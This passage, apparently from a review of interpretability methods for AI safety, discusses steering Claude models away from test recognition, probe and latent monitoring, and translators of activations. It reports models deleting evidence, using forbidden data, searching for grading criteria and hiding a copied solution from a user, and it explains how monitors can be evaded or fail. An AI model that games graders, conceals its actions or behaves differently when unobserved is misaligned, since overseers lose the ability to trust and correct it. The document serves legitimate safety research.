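
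The control also has two gaps. The random latents were steered at the same strength as the chosen latents, but the contrastive vectors varied in length, so the control doesn't properly cover them. As in the SHIFT experiment, a stricter control would also draw on the same shortlist, which here means steering away from the other latents in the top tens, such as those for sexual roleplay and JSON. If that also caused misaligned actions, the labels would have contributed less than they seem to.

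In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had been leaking its techniques to students. It learned of a coming compliance scan and a maintenance window when it could delete the evidence without a record. Normally, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from a contrastive vector for being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic sees this as a sign that recognizing the test, even without saying so, may have influenced the model's normal answer. But the steered model didn't discuss the deletion, which was unusual for misaligned answers to these scenarios. Anthropic concedes that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning.

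The effect varied between test sets. On 50 research sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 always said it was in a test and never misbehaved. Steering raised the rate of misaligned actions to a few percent, or one to a few scenarios, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. On financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero whatever the researchers did.

Anthropic also repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, where steering produced many more misaligned actions than it did in the final model, and in some cases more than Sonnet 4 took. Anthropic concludes from this difference that some of the model's improvement during training didn't depend on recognising tests.

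In longer tests, where another model played the user and set up the situation, two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One was the latent for fake or suspicious content. For example, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use", but with this latent suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this violated the policy. Mostly, the model went along with harmful instructions or suggestive scenarios more often, and it didn't pursue harmful goals of its own.

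### Predicting behaviour without steering

Steering changes the activations, so it doesn't show how much the latents matter in unmodified runs. To test this, the researchers ran each of the 100 honeypots ten times without steering and checked whether the four latents could predict the answers. They used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned tests in so many answers that too few others were left for comparison.

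The latents' average activations over the prompt and answer did moderately well at separating answers that mentioned a test from those that didn't, but the latents could simply be responding to the mention. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the latents predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. All the predictions were weaker when they used activations from the prompt alone. Anthropic concludes that the latents explain only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

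Even this small part is hard to interpret. Ten runs of one prompt have identical activations on the prompt's tokens, so those activations can distinguish scenarios but can't explain why the model misbehaves in only some runs of the same scenario. Scenarios that look more artificial may also be less tempting, in which case the latents would predict good behaviour without causing it.

A developer couldn't use these four latents as an alarm for misaligned actions. They did better as a clue about what to investigate.

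### Separating test recognition from ethics

The steering results have another possible explanation. A direction might represent both being in a test and behaving ethically. Steering away from it would then weaken both, and the model would misbehave more even if its recognition of tests had never influenced its actions.

Anthropic says it can't definitively rule out this explanation, but considers it less likely because of what the directions appear to mean. The contrastive prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, and neither the texts that activate the SAE latents nor the tokens those latents promote suggest that the latents represent ethics. This part of the argument therefore relies on labels, which have known weaknesses.

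It is least convincing for the latent labelled "fake or suspicious content", which promotes the token "fraud", among others. In a scenario where the model could falsify financial records, this latent might respond to the crime as well as to the artificial setting, and suppressing the latent could make the model less likely to notice the crime. The example with the forbidden data is some evidence against this, because the steered model still recognised that it was breaking the rules.

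Researchers could resolve much of this argument by applying the same steering in situations that the model doesn't take for tests. If the model misbehaved just as much there, the directions would have to contain something besides test recognition. The closest evidence so far comes from the financial crime scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in only 10% of them, and steering never made it misbehave. That fits Anthropic's interpretation, but the model may have been further from misbehaving in those scenarios even without steering.

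They could also measure an ethics direction and remove it. Suppose $r$ is a direction of length one that separates the model's activations when it acts well from those when it acts badly, in equally artificial scenarios. Any steering direction $v$ can then be replaced with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot r)\, r$$

Steering with $v'$ leaves the activations along $r$ unchanged. If misaligned actions still rose with $v'$, the mixture explanation would be much weaker, though not ruled out, because ethical behaviour probably depends on more than one direction. Someone would also have to sort the examples into good and bad, so the human judgement would come from a grader instead of the labels.

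### Snapshot comparison in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic kept using the unsupervised comparison for its next models. For the Claude Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026), published in February, researchers inspected the latents that rose or fell most between several stages of post-training. They report no particularly concerning patterns. Latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy rose on tests of honesty, and latents for AIs in science fiction fell on the misbehaviour scenarios. A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content rose on a wide range of tests, and the researchers don't explain why. They published examples of the more notable and interpretable latents, so the card may omit large changes in latents that nobody could interpret.

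The researchers no longer took their steering directions from the comparison. They used four contrastive vectors for evaluation awareness and no SAE latents. They also improved their controls by building them the same way, from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

Only one of the four vectors had much effect. Steering away from it moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the longer tests, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an application's developer. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero. Anthropic offers two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real settings than the tests suggest, or reasoning about whether it is in a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case that reasoning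 would also occur in real use.

The steering was also incomplete. On the blackmail scenarios, it nearly eliminated the model's mentions of tests, but a tool that translates activations into text still found signs of evaluation awareness in a fairly large share of answers. The experiment therefore can't show how Opus 4.6 would behave if it were fully convinced that a scenario was real.

### From comparison to targeted monitoring

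Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives a reason to trust snapshot rankings less. The researchers compared the model before and after post-training to explain why it sometimes took reckless actions, such as searching a computer's memory for passwords. They found no clear correlation between how much a latent's activation had changed and how much steering with it affected the behaviour. A latent's effect on behaviour also often changed during training.

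This weakens one inference about Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had argued that the rise in the latent for fake content during training was probably part of the reason the model behaved better, because suppressing the latent caused misbehaviour. That argument depends on the latent having a similar effect throughout training. For Mythos Preview, a plain text search of the training data for key phrases or commands sometimes explained a behaviour when the latents couldn't.

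A latent's label also did not reliably predict the effect of steering with it. Steering Mythos Preview towards a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made it stop searching for passwords, because it recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Steering away from the latent also stopped the search, but because the model tried ordinary methods and never considered looking for passwords.

Most of the work on Mythos Preview's internals started from a list of concerns, including deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and evaluation awareness. The researchers used pairs of contrasting texts to find SAE latents for each concern, and added latents they had noticed in individual transcripts. They then regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those where a latent's peak activation was in the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged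 transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was merely reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

The monitoring caught the model searching a file system for its grading criteria while a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another transcript, the text-translation tool's output suggested that the model was thinking about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE latent for this. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. Without one, ranking latents between snapshots would also have missed the model's thoughts about a grader.

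Anthropic went further towards targeted monitoring with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (June 2026) describes probes, small classifiers trained on the model's activations to detect concepts chosen in advance, including dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness. The researchers ran the probes on every transcript during most of post-training. They sometimes fixed problems the probes revealed, but never rewarded or penalised the model directly for its probe scores. Doing so could have taught it to evade the probes. Unlike the Opus 4.6 card, this one has no separate section on ranking latents between snapshots.

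Probes can cover far more text than a person reading top-ten lists, and they don't depend on whether an SAE learned the right latent. They are less suited to finding a concern that nobody has listed, though they can still do so by luck. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 had found the finished solution to a coding task in the project's history, copied from it, and presented the result to the user without mentioning this.

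## Where human judgement enters when features have no names

Researchers chose in advance which concepts Anthropic's probes would detect, but they decided which latents mattered in its snapshot rankings only after the rankings were made. Someone made a choice like this in each of the eight cases, though at different points and in different forms.

| Case | How features were found | How they were selected | What was done with them | What supplied the judgement |
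|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | statistics of activations, SAE latents, altered weights | mostly no selection | flagged inputs | a trusted set |
| Weight changes | singular vectors of a weight difference | largest 20 per matrix | flagged inputs, subtracted directions | an earlier model and ordinary chats |
| Base and chat models | crosscoders, diff-SAEs | relative norm, latent scaling | measured their effect on predictions | the base model, then readers |
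| Unrelated models and narrow fine-tuning | crosscoders with reserved latents | labels in one study, relative norm in the other | steered | labels, graders and known flaws |
| Emergent misalignment | an SAE | change in activation, then effect under steering | steered, monitored | a grader with a definition of evil |
| Removing features | SAEs, a planted backdoor | reading, or a rule | ablated them, cleaned data, retrained | a reader, gender labels or examples of an attack |
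| Blind audit | an SAE | strength on a suggestive sentence | read the texts that activated them | the sentence, then a reader |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | an SAE, contrasting prompts | rise between snapshots, then labels | suppressed them during tests | labels, prompts and a grader |

The differences in the last column are explained by the task rather than the extraction method, since seven of the eight cases used some kind of sparse dictionary. A developer who only wants to detect a change can put all the judgement into choosing the reference, which is a trusted set or an earlier model. Deciding whether the change is bad requires someone to describe what counts as bad, and either a grader applies that description to outputs or a reader applies it to latents. The weight monitor caught most of the backdoors, but the same subtraction also restored hazardous knowledge that developers had trained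 a model to forget, because nothing in the monitor's reference distinguished the fault from the safeguard.

One source of judgement can sometimes replace another. A rule that used gender labels removed features from the biography classifier about as well as a reader did. With the dummy backdoor, nobody selected a feature, but the defender still had to know what the hidden backdoor made the model do. The blind audit had no such substitute, because the teams had to produce a description to win. OpenAI did use a grader for malice to choose latent #10, but the latent later became more active in a model that had become deceptive without scoring as malicious, so it was useful beyond what the grader's wording covered.

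The timing of the judgement also matters. Researchers choose a trusted set or a pair of contrasting prompts before they see any results, but they label features when they already have a ranked list and some idea of what they hope to find in it. Those hopes may have influenced the choice of the four latents for Sonnet 4.5, since the experiment left out other latents that ranked higher on the same lists.

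### Consistency as a substitute for labels

Older research tried to replace human judgement with logic. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction that shows whether a model treats a statement as true. They reasoned that truth follows logical rules that few other features are likely to follow. For example, if a statement has a 90% chance of being true, its negation has a 10% chance.

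Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations. They then normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, to remove the obvious difference between the two endings. Finally, they train a probe that turns the activations for a statement into a probability $p$. For question $i$, with statements $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$, the loss is

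$$\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Neither term uses the correct answer.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the rule doesn't single out truth. For any property that splits the questions into two groups, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives each question's first statement 1 and its second 0 in one group, and the reverse in the other. In an example with four film reviews, each followed by a random word, the first statement calls the review positive and the second calls it negative.

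| Review | Added word | Sentiment probe | Loss | Word probe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Positive | Shed | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Negative | Banana | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Negative | Shed | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The word probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but its output does not depend on the review. A second proof covers probes that are less than certain. It shows that replacing any probe's probability $p$ with $1-p$ on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, once the loss is slightly corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike.

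These proofs show that bad solutions exist, but not whether training would find them. Both statements about a review contain the same added word, so a word probe has to track how the word combines with the answer, which might have been hard for a linear probe to read from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. After the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word every time.

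In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. That prompt also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, so it was reasonable for the model to predict her view. A third version described only her general attitude, which was relevant to texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on those texts, while doing fairly well on the others.

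CCS also needed some human help that doesn't appear in its loss. Swapping a consistent probe's two answers leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which answer means "true". The standard evaluation chooses the assignment that agrees better with the correct labels. The consistency rule also seemed to contribute little to CCS's performance. In the original experiments, taking the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired activations was 97–98% as effective.

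Later researchers tried to remove the distractions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between paired statements and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. Cleaning the activations more thoroughly helps only if knowledge is then the most prominent difference left. Farquhar and colleagues expect a deeper problem to remain after any such fix, because a model that can represent its own knowledge can also represent someone else's beliefs, and both sets of beliefs are consistent.

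The same weakness affects other functional criteria. Early crosscoders made some features shared by two models look exclusive to one, and impaired SAEs did as well as trained ones on targeted edits. Several features can satisfy the same criterion, and training or ranking then favours the most prominent one. The choice may not matter as long as the inputs stay the same. For example, a probe for Alice's opinion and a probe for the truth give the same answers whenever Alice is right, so a developer would discover which one they had only when she was wrong.

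### The same latent in a second dictionary

A monitor tied to latent #10 uses a number that has meaning only within one SAE. If the developer retrains the SAE, the new one may have no latent that does the same job.

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different latents. But other researchers found that the spaces these latents span are similar, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues offered an explanation that fits both results. The unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and fall into small groups, and each group covers a region that SAEs from other training runs also cover but divide differently.

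Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. An algorithm paired each SAE's latents one to one with the reference's to maximise total similarity, once using the encoder directions, which detect a latent, and once using the decoder directions, which write it. The table covers SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that both pairings matched a latent to the same one in the reference, and a close match also requires cosine similarities above 0.7 for both directions.

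| SAE design | Training tokens | Same partner | Close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| Standard (ReLU) | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard (ReLU) | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The smaller runs were nearly as good as the reference on the usual tests of quality. The reconstruction gap was modest at 5 million tokens and almost zero at 25 million. Scores for automatic labels and targeted edits went up in some settings and down in others. A developer who looked only at those tests would conclude that the dictionaries were interchangeable, even though fewer than a third of the BatchTopK latents had a close match.

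The true instability may be worse than the table shows. In two of the paper's three examples of paired latents, both members have the same index number, 2782 in one case and 1507 in the other. With thousands of latents, that would be unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. Different starting weights would probably have lowered the agreement. More data isn't guaranteed to fix the instability. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on a fraction of the data will converge on the full-data dictionary, but their proof assumes that only one set of features minimises the loss, which nobody has shown for a real language model.

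Names aren't a reliable way to track a latent from one dictionary to another. One latent was described as responding to medical words, particularly about cancer, while its partner was described as responding to mathematical expressions and code. Both pairings matched these two latents, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Good labels aren't a reliable sign of a faithful dictionary either. When Ghosh and colleagues trained on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible, automatic label scores were higher than with random activations in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse.

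In the invented example of the customer service model, latent B averaged 0.90 after fine-tuning, and its alarm threshold was 0.60. Suppose the company retrains its SAE and moves the alarm to B's nearest partner in the new SAE. If nothing else in the activations lies along the new direction, a text at 0.90 along the old one reaches 0.90 × 0.7 = 0.63 along a partner with a cosine of 0.7, which barely triggers the alarm. With a cosine of 0.454, the average for paired decoder directions in the smallest BatchTopK run, the text reaches 0.41 and does not trigger it.

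The simplest remedy is to save the direction and ignore later dictionaries. This works as long as the language model stays the same, but an update can change how the model uses the direction even if the numbers still fit. A developer could also monitor a whole region, as the work of Gerasimov and colleagues suggests. Suppose one dictionary has a latent pointing along B, and another covers the same plane with two latents at 45 degrees to B, one on each side. Each of those two reads 0.64 on the text above, but their combined length is √(0.64² + 0.64²) = 0.9, as before. With either remedy, the developer should measure the false alarms and misses again, because a passing score on reconstruction doesn't show that the monitor still works.

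Methods that never refer to a particular latent avoid most of this problem. Researchers can recalculate the count of active latents and the Mahalanobis distance for a new dictionary or model without matching its latents to the old ones. Steering with a known latent, or monitoring one from an earlier investigation, requires finding that latent's counterpart in the new one.

### Translating activations into words

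Developers worked without names because labelling features is laborious and because they might trust a wrong label. Since at least 2024, researchers have trained language models to answer questions about activations directly, which removes much of the labour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the motive, saying that earlier tools such as SAEs have taught researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves".

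One kind of translator is the activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Its training includes answering questions with known answers, such as whether a text is positive, and predicting the text before or after the token that produced an activation. Anthropic tested oracles on four auditing tasks. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the researchers asked the oracle what the word was. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tasks, although they had trained only on activations from the original models, which had no secrets. On the fourth, ordinary prompting could make the model reveal its secret.

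An oracle answers only the questions people think to ask, so it is less suited to finding faults nobody suspects. It may also infer something the model had not. If a model represents several facts about a user but not that the user is Irish, an oracle trained to guess nationality might infer this from those facts. Rewording a question can also change the results. In a separate experiment with a simple training recipe, it moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle in that experiment also explained an answer about bypassing electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names.

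That experiment comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which introduces a translator that needs no questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

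$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The design resembles an SAE with English in place of the dictionary. Both models first learn from summaries written by Claude, because without that start the verbaliser produced nonsense. NLAs for three Claude models captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations. They had captured about 30–40% after the summaries alone.

This seems to be the text-translation tool that revealed signs of test recognition in Opus 4.6 and thoughts about a grader in Mythos Preview. Researchers also used it to find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translations kept mentioning Russian, even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated some training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and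 they found such data.

The translations contain many false statements, and their frequency stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, an NLA might correctly describe the subject and then name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor most wants.

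Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training target itself in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but a false description could contain enough too. In a laboratory, "the red bottle" can pick out the right bottle whether or not its contents match its label. They prefer tests that don't depend on the explanation, such as replacing a "Texas" feature with a "California" one and checking whether the model names Sacramento instead of Austin as the state capital.

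In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft paper about one released natural language autoencoder (NLA), Denamganaï (2026) tested how well the reconstructor, which rebuilds an activation from its description, could distinguish right descriptions from wrong ones. He used the reconstructor as the judge because no human reader has as much information about what the descriptions mean. Descriptions of the right activation scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the two descriptions differed only in one false claim, the true one scored better just 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. The false claims were about the conversation, so anyone could check them against the transcript. The test didn't cover claims that could only be checked against the model's processing.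 Having another model paraphrase the descriptions changed the reconstructions very little, so the two halves of the NLA don't seem to have developed a private code.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and rewarded true claims for a short period at the end. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere except in detecting concepts the researchers had injected. When they rewarded true claims from the start, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Longer training without that reward kept improving reconstruction, but the NLAs became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem or which historical period it recognised in a text.

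Bazzani and Mossing also found that NLAs can bring out knowledge a model fails to report. Qwen guessed an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did much better from the essay alone. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the plain transcript for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

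The best evidence for translation comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who returned to Anthropic's auditing game. They gave an AI agent different tools and asked it to find the model's hidden objective. The agent could succeed with an NLA even without access to any training data, while an SAE didn't reliably help in any setup. The NLA had never been trained on the planted documents, but it started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on them. The choice of layer also mattered, because the output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the reward models behind them. The NLA also helped when the agent could search all the training data, but not when it could search only the pre-training documents, because a plain search then found the planted ones almost immediately.

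Another advantage is that a translator can still work after a small model update. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs trained on an original model work on lightly fine-tuned versions with little loss in the variance explained. A developer comparing versions could therefore translate both, or the difference between them, without training a new dictionary.

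Translation costs less than paying people to read latents, but using it for monitoring takes a lot of compute. An NLA writes around 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. An SAE or a probe adds almost no compute to running the model. The translator may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoor triggers, which a model may be unable to describe even when other methods can detect them.

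NLAs therefore weaken the argument from labour much more than the argument from error. They also suggest a different order of work. In the emergent misalignment study, researchers measured what latents did and then named them. With an NLA, an auditor can start with a fluent guess that seems worth testing, without having to trust it, and then check it by steering, changing the prompt or searching the training data, as the researchers did with the Russian answers.

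### Concepts without a word

For most unnamed features, the missing name is a minor obstacle. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at discovering "unknown" concepts, by which they mean concepts a researcher couldn't have specified in advance as the answer to a question. Such a concept may still be familiar. Everybody understands surprise, for example, but a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts which headlines people click on. In their account, the SAE lists candidate concepts, and a person then describes the useful ones in words.

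Peng and colleagues explain the poor results on known concepts in the same way. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than those built on the raw activations, which is unsurprising because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original. But unlike a classifier, an SAE doesn't need the concept to be specified in advance. This is a good argument for using SAEs early in an investigation, but it helps less with a feature that remains hard to describe after someone has looked at it, because Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description.

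The best-known study of such concepts used chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four top grandmasters some of what it had learned.

Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. Two filters then shortened the list without anyone naming a concept. The first checked whether a concept could be taught. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions for the concept, then tested whether it chose better moves in other positions for that concept. The second filter kept concepts that were expressed better in AlphaZero's games than in human games, and so were likely to be new to people.

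The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then tried new positions, and all four did better than at the start, although nobody had given them a verbal definition of the concepts.

The study had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from getting used to the test or to AlphaZero's general style. The grandmasters may also have put the ideas into words for themselves. Still, the result suggests that experts can use examples to learn a concept that a program represents, without anyone defining it for them. A safety reviewer could perhaps learn an unnamed latent in the same way, by studying texts that activate it and texts that narrowly fail to.

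Some researchers would go further and leave people out, using anomaly detection to compare the model's processing with an unlabelled record of normal processing. The case for this is strongest in deployment, where no person could read a description of every token in time to stop a harmful action. It is weaker where people can't recognise the failure themselves. Suppose a model has learned to predict the beliefs of its human supervisors, whose beliefs are always correct on the trusted data. If something later deceives them, the model still predicts their beliefs in the usual way, so the detector doesn't flag anything. The record of normal processing doesn't show whether the model was predicting the truth or the supervisors' beliefs, just as a probe's consistency doesn't show whether it tracks the truth or a particular person's opinion.

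Supporters can answer that people can verify many cases with enough effort, and that a broad trusted set built from those cases would cover the rare disasters that matter most. They accept that the detector needs something more for cases people cannot check, and interpretability is one candidate.

Verbal descriptions are useful in practice because they let people check one another. A developer can put a description into a grader's instructions, work out what it predicts about a new situation, or show it to a colleague who disagrees. The description can be incomplete and still serve these purposes, and even a wrong one gives the colleague a claim to refute. The grandmasters could do without such descriptions because their answers could be checked against AlphaZero's moves. A reviewer who had learned from examples to recognise deceptive processing would have no correct answers to check against,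 and could respond to a colleague's doubts only with more examples.
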